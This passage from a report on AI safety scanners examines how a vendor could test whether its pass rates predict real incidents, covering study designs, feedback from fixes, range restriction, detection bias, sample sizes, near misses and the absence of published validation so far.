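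The scanner should therefore compete with a forecast based on the type of application and another based on the previous period's rate. One way to score them is to ask how probable each forecast made the actual outcome. Suppose the scanner forecasts five incidents in a group of systems, last year's rate implies ten, and six occur. If incidents happen independently at a constant rate, the probability of K incidents when the forecast is λ is

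λ^K × e^(−λ) / K!

Six incidents had a probability of 14.6% under the scanner's forecast and 6.3% under the rival forecast. The scanner's forecast did better in this group, but the vendor would need to test many groups to rule out luck.

The vendor should also compare systems in use at the same time. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* combined several public measures of AI incidents and usage. It found that incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage more than quadrupled each year, so the ratio of incidents to usage fell by over 80% over the period. The exact fall is uncertain because the incident measure mixes real harms with lawsuits and with misuse that companies blocked. If pass rates rose over the same years, they would correlate with the falling incident rate even if they could not show which systems were riskier.

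### Three study designs

A vendor could collect the evidence in three ways.

| Design | What the vendor compares | What it can show | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Results of old probes on versions with and without incidents | Whether the scanner would have given a warning | Affected companies and their model providers |
| Case-control study | Earlier scores of systems with and without incidents | Whether low scores are more common before incidents | Scanner vendors, insurers and customers |
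| Prospective cohort | Later incidents among systems with different scores | The incident rate at each score | Scanner vendors, customers and model providers |

A replay study takes probes released before an incident and runs them on the version of the system that failed. (OpenAI's deployment simulation instead replays users' conversations.) This requires that the company kept the system's instructions, tools and settings, and that the provider still offers the same model. Some evidence may be gone by the time anyone investigates. For example, a malicious web page that hijacked an agent may have changed.

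A replay study also needs systems that had no incident. Suppose a scanner flags 18 of 20 systems that had incidents and 85 of 100 similar systems that did not. A flag is then almost useless as a warning, because the scanner flags 90% of the first group and 85% of the second.

Replay is particularly prone to hindsight. Suppose a vendor's current probes flag 30 of 40 systems that had incidents, but the vendor wrote many of those probes in response to the incidents. If the probes that existed before the incidents flag only 12, the scanner would have flagged 30% of these systems in advance rather than 75%. The vendor must also use the detectors and thresholds from that time, since it may have adjusted them after learning what went wrong.

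Researchers who predict vulnerabilities in software have made the same mistake. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) uses the term "time travel" for studies that split their data at random, so that a model can train on later code and be tested on earlier code. A review, *Data Preparation for Software Vulnerability Prediction* (2021), cites a study in which models did significantly worse when they could learn only from vulnerabilities known at the time of training. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) recommends reconstructing what people knew at each date, including which code they believed to be safe. A scanner vendor should likewise reconstruct which systems had no known incidents at each date, because a system that looks safe in January may turn out in June to have been leaking data since before then.

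A case-control study, the design that Allodi and Massacci used for software flaws, suits rare incidents because the vendor doesn't have to wait for new ones. The vendor should match systems by type, period and exposure. Suppose 30 of 50 systems with incidents had low scores, compared with 60 of 200 without. Ignoring the matching for simplicity, the odds ratio is

(30 / 20) / (60 / 140) = 3.5.

For rare incidents, this means systems with low scores had roughly 3.5 times the incident rate of the others. Unless the vendor also knows the overall rate, it cannot tell from the study whether low-scoring systems have 4 incidents per 100 system-years or 40. The scores must date from before the incidents, because a company may fix its system and scan it again after an incident.

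A prospective cohort study follows every scanned system forward, so it can measure incident rates directly. Systems change during the study, so the vendor has to count each system's time under the score it had then. If a chatbot scores 85% in January and 95% after an update in July, it should contribute half a year to each score group. This design needs the most cooperation, since the vendor has the scores, its customers know about the incidents, and model providers often have the best records of usage.

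The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which led the work on *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, could compare test results with later insurance claims. The company sets a standard for AI agents, arranges audits against it and offers insurance, as Fortune (2025) reported. The price of the insurance depends partly on how safe the system appears. However, a claim appears only when a customer reports a loss that the policy covers.

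### When owners fix what the scan finds

A useful scanner can look worthless in a cohort study if customers act on its reports. Suppose it flags 20 of 100 systems. Without fixes, half of the flagged systems and 5% of the others would have an incident. The owners fix the flagged systems, which lowers the risk for those systems to 5%, the same as for the others.

| Scan result | Systems | Incidents without fixes | Incidents after fixes |
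|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 20 | 10 | 1 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 4 | 4 |

The scan led to fixes that prevented nine of the 14 incidents that would otherwise have occurred. Because both groups have an incident rate of 5% after the fixes, the original scan result seems to predict nothing.

Doctors face this problem with models that predict which patients will deteriorate. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure. If doctors treat the patients in time, the model appears to have overestimated the risk. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* finds that after doctors start using a model, it may separate high-risk from low-risk patients less well because its use is helping patients.

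The same work shows that a model can remain accurate while doing harm. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts some patients will die even with intensive treatment. Doctors withhold the treatment, the patients die, and the prediction appears correct. Something similar could happen if a company responded to a low scan score by neglecting a product instead of fixing it.

A vendor can reduce the problem by recording every fix, rescanning the system and using the new score for the forecast. That tests whether the score of the repaired system predicts incidents. To test whether scanning prevents incidents, the vendor would need a randomised trial. Balcarcel and colleagues suggest randomising whole hospitals or teams, and a scanner vendor could randomise companies. In the example above, scanned companies would have five incidents per 100 systems and unscanned companies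 would have 14. Withholding a report of a serious flaw would be hard to justify, so the trial might instead offer extra probes to half the companies.

A third option is to make two forecasts for each system, one assuming that the owner fixes the flaws and one assuming they don't. Doctors call this prediction under intervention. Without a randomised trial, the forecasts depend on strong assumptions, because owners who ignore a scan report probably differ in other ways from owners who act on it.

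### When only high scorers go into use

A high pass mark for release narrows the range of scores that the vendor can study, and a standard formula shows how much this weakens the correlation with incidents. If r is the correlation between scores and incident rates among all systems, and u is the spread of scores among released systems divided by the original spread, the correlation among released systems is

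r × u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

If the correlation is −0.6 among all systems, and the scores of released systems have a third of the original spread, the correlation among released systems is only about −0.24. The formula assumes that the incident rate falls in a straight line as scores rise, with the same scatter at every score.

Companies seeking insurance or certification may fix problems before their systems are tested. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, AIUC helps a company close gaps before the technical tests for certification. That is sensible if the aim is to prevent losses, but a study of certified systems alone would include few with poor results. A vendor could widen the range of results by including systems released before their companies began scanning, or low-risk internal tools with weaker requirements.

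### When careful firms find more incidents

Firms that scan their systems often may also be better at noticing failures. Suppose two firms each have ten data leaks a year, but the one that scans more finds eight of them and the other finds two. If the firm that scans more also has the higher pass rate, it will appear to have four times as many leaks despite that higher rate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that agent failures are often silent, because an agent can keep running normally while producing plausible but wrong results.

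Comparisons of security spending and incidents can mislead in similar ways. The cyber insurer Coalition (2026), which has its own services to sell, writes that businesses are spending more than ever on security but are twice as likely to have an incident as five years ago. Attackers have also changed their methods, and better tools may reveal more attacks, so this does not show that the tools fail.

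The best remedy is to look equally hard for failures in every system, for example by running the same detector on a random sample of each company's logs. If logs and customer complaints record incidents separately, the vendor can use the overlap between them to estimate roughly how many incidents both missed, a method called capture-recapture. A vendor without access to logs could count only failures that are hard to miss, such as unauthorised payments, but it would have far fewer incidents to study.

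### How many incidents a study needs

Suppose half the systems have high scores and half have low scores, with true rates of 2 and 4 incidents per 100 system-years. The vendor wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference (80% power), using a two-sided test with a 5% chance of a false positive when there is no difference. Formulas from Cundill and Alexander (2015), in *Sample size calculations for skewed distributions*, give the total number of system-years:

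N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × (1/0.02 + 1/0.04) / (ln 2)² ≈ 2,450.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, the 0.84 from the 80% power, and ln 2 from the ratio between the two rates. Each group needs about 1,225 system-years, or 2,450 in total. Over that time, the vendor would expect about 25 incidents among high scorers and 49 among low scorers, or 74 in total. A simpler formula that compares the rates directly gives almost the same totals, 2,355 system-years and 71 incidents.

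A vendor that followed 300 systems would need about eight years to collect 2,450 system-years. By then, the frozen scanner and most of the systems would be long out of date.

Detecting a smaller difference takes much more data. For rates of 3 and 4 incidents per 100 system-years, the vendor would need about 11,100 system-years and 390 incidents. Groups of unequal size also raise the total. If the rates were 2 and 4 again but only one system in ten had a low score, as might happen when companies screen systems before release, the vendor would need about 5,000 system-years.

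These figures assume that incidents are independent and that systems with similar scores have similar risks. But a few badly run systems may have repeated incidents. *Temperature-controlled Laminar Airflow (TLA) in symptomatic severe asthma* describes a trial for which researchers planned to recruit at least 222 patients, without allowing for such clustering. They later found that the number of attacks per patient varied 2.3 times as much as they had assumed. Allowing for even a factor of two would have required more than 444 patients.

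Clustering of incidents between companies could be worse for AI, because three providers supply the models for over 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. One new jailbreak could cause incidents at hundreds of companies that use the same model, which would statistically be closer to one event than to hundreds of independent ones.

### Pooling records and counting near misses

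Pooling records from several vendors or insurers would shorten the wait. Coalition analyses claims from more than 100,000 policyholders. If one in twenty policyholders at an insurer of that size ran one scanned AI system, the insurer would collect 2,450 system-years in about six months. It might still have to wait for the outcomes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* says that useful claims data can take a year or more to reach the people who set prices and standards.

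The same report urges insurers to build a shared database of AI incidents, but notes that they have historically withheld data that might give them an advantage in new markets. It cites aviation, where airlines and crews report problems to anonymised industry-wide schemes. Validating a scanner would also require a score for every system from the same frozen scanner and a record of each system's exposure, and anonymisation must leave some way to link both to the incidents.

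Measuring a more frequent outcome, such as near misses, would also help. A near miss is a failure that another safeguard stopped before it did harm. For example, a filter might block a chatbot's reply that contains a customer's address. If near misses were ten times as common as incidents, and their rates differed between the groups by the same ratio, the study would need only 245 system-years, though still about 74 events.

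But near misses can move in the opposite direction from incidents. Suppose a system produces 100 dangerous answers a month and its filter blocks 80, leaving 20 incidents. If a better filter blocks 95, near misses rise from 80 to 95 while incidents fall from 20 to five. A vendor should therefore count all 100 dangerous answers if it scans the model without its filter, and only those that got through if it scans the whole application.

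Before using near misses in place of incidents, the vendor should use past data to check that systems with more near misses per conversation later had more incidents per conversation. The relationship should also hold within each type of application. If one near miss in 50 becomes an incident in internal tools but one in five does in banking chatbots, a banking chatbot has ten times the incident risk of an internal tool with the same near-miss rate. The vendor should then confirm that scan scores predict near misses and incidents in the same direction, and repeat the check when safeguards change.

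Confirmed attack attempts are more common still, and EPSS forecasts them for ordinary software flaws. But the number of attempts on a chatbot depends mostly on how attractive a target it is. A bank's chatbot could receive thousands of attacks and resist them all. Attempt counts can therefore test whether a scanner prioritizes the techniques attackers use, but to test pass rates, the vendor should measure the share of attempts that succeed.

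### What vendors have published so far

No scanner vendor appears to have published a comparison of its pass rates with later incidents, although a web search could miss a study that a vendor shares only with its customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes more generally that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict real-world behaviour. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers across more than 300,000 real interactions. This shows that a good score does not rule out failures. To show whether better scores meant fewer failures, a study would have to compare models with different scores.

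Insurers do not have much better evidence that test scores predict claims. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends using test results to set prices because they describe the current system, while claims records quickly go out of date. But it leaves insurers to learn from early audits which tests are most predictive. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026), which models the cost of insuring AI agents, uses assumed losses because systematic claims histories do not yet exist. For now, an insurer that charges less for a high score is relying on a plausible assumption that nobody has tested against claims records.

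The interviews by Li, Tang and colleagues suggest practical reasons for the lack of validation. Developers often did not know whether anyone used their benchmarks. One had put a benchmark online and presented it at a conference, but said, "We didn't really know how our benchmark was being used". Only one of the five regularly updated a published benchmark. The others cited cost, a lack of incentives or difficulty getting new data.

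The participants who worked in industry said they judged the safety of deployed systems by red-teaming, user logs and user feedback instead of published benchmarks. The companies with the best records of failures therefore had little need for public benchmarks, and the people who built those benchmarks could not see the records. The five participants were recruited mainly through the researchers' own contacts and cannot represent the whole field, and they built benchmarks, not commercial scanners. A scanner vendor is better placed to get failure records because it has paying customers and could offer them a discount in return for incident and usage data.

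Li, Tang and colleagues suggest that a body such as NIST could collect and share information about how companies use benchmarks. That would help developers decide which tests to maintain, but a vendor would still need its customers' incident records to find out whether its scores predict incidents.
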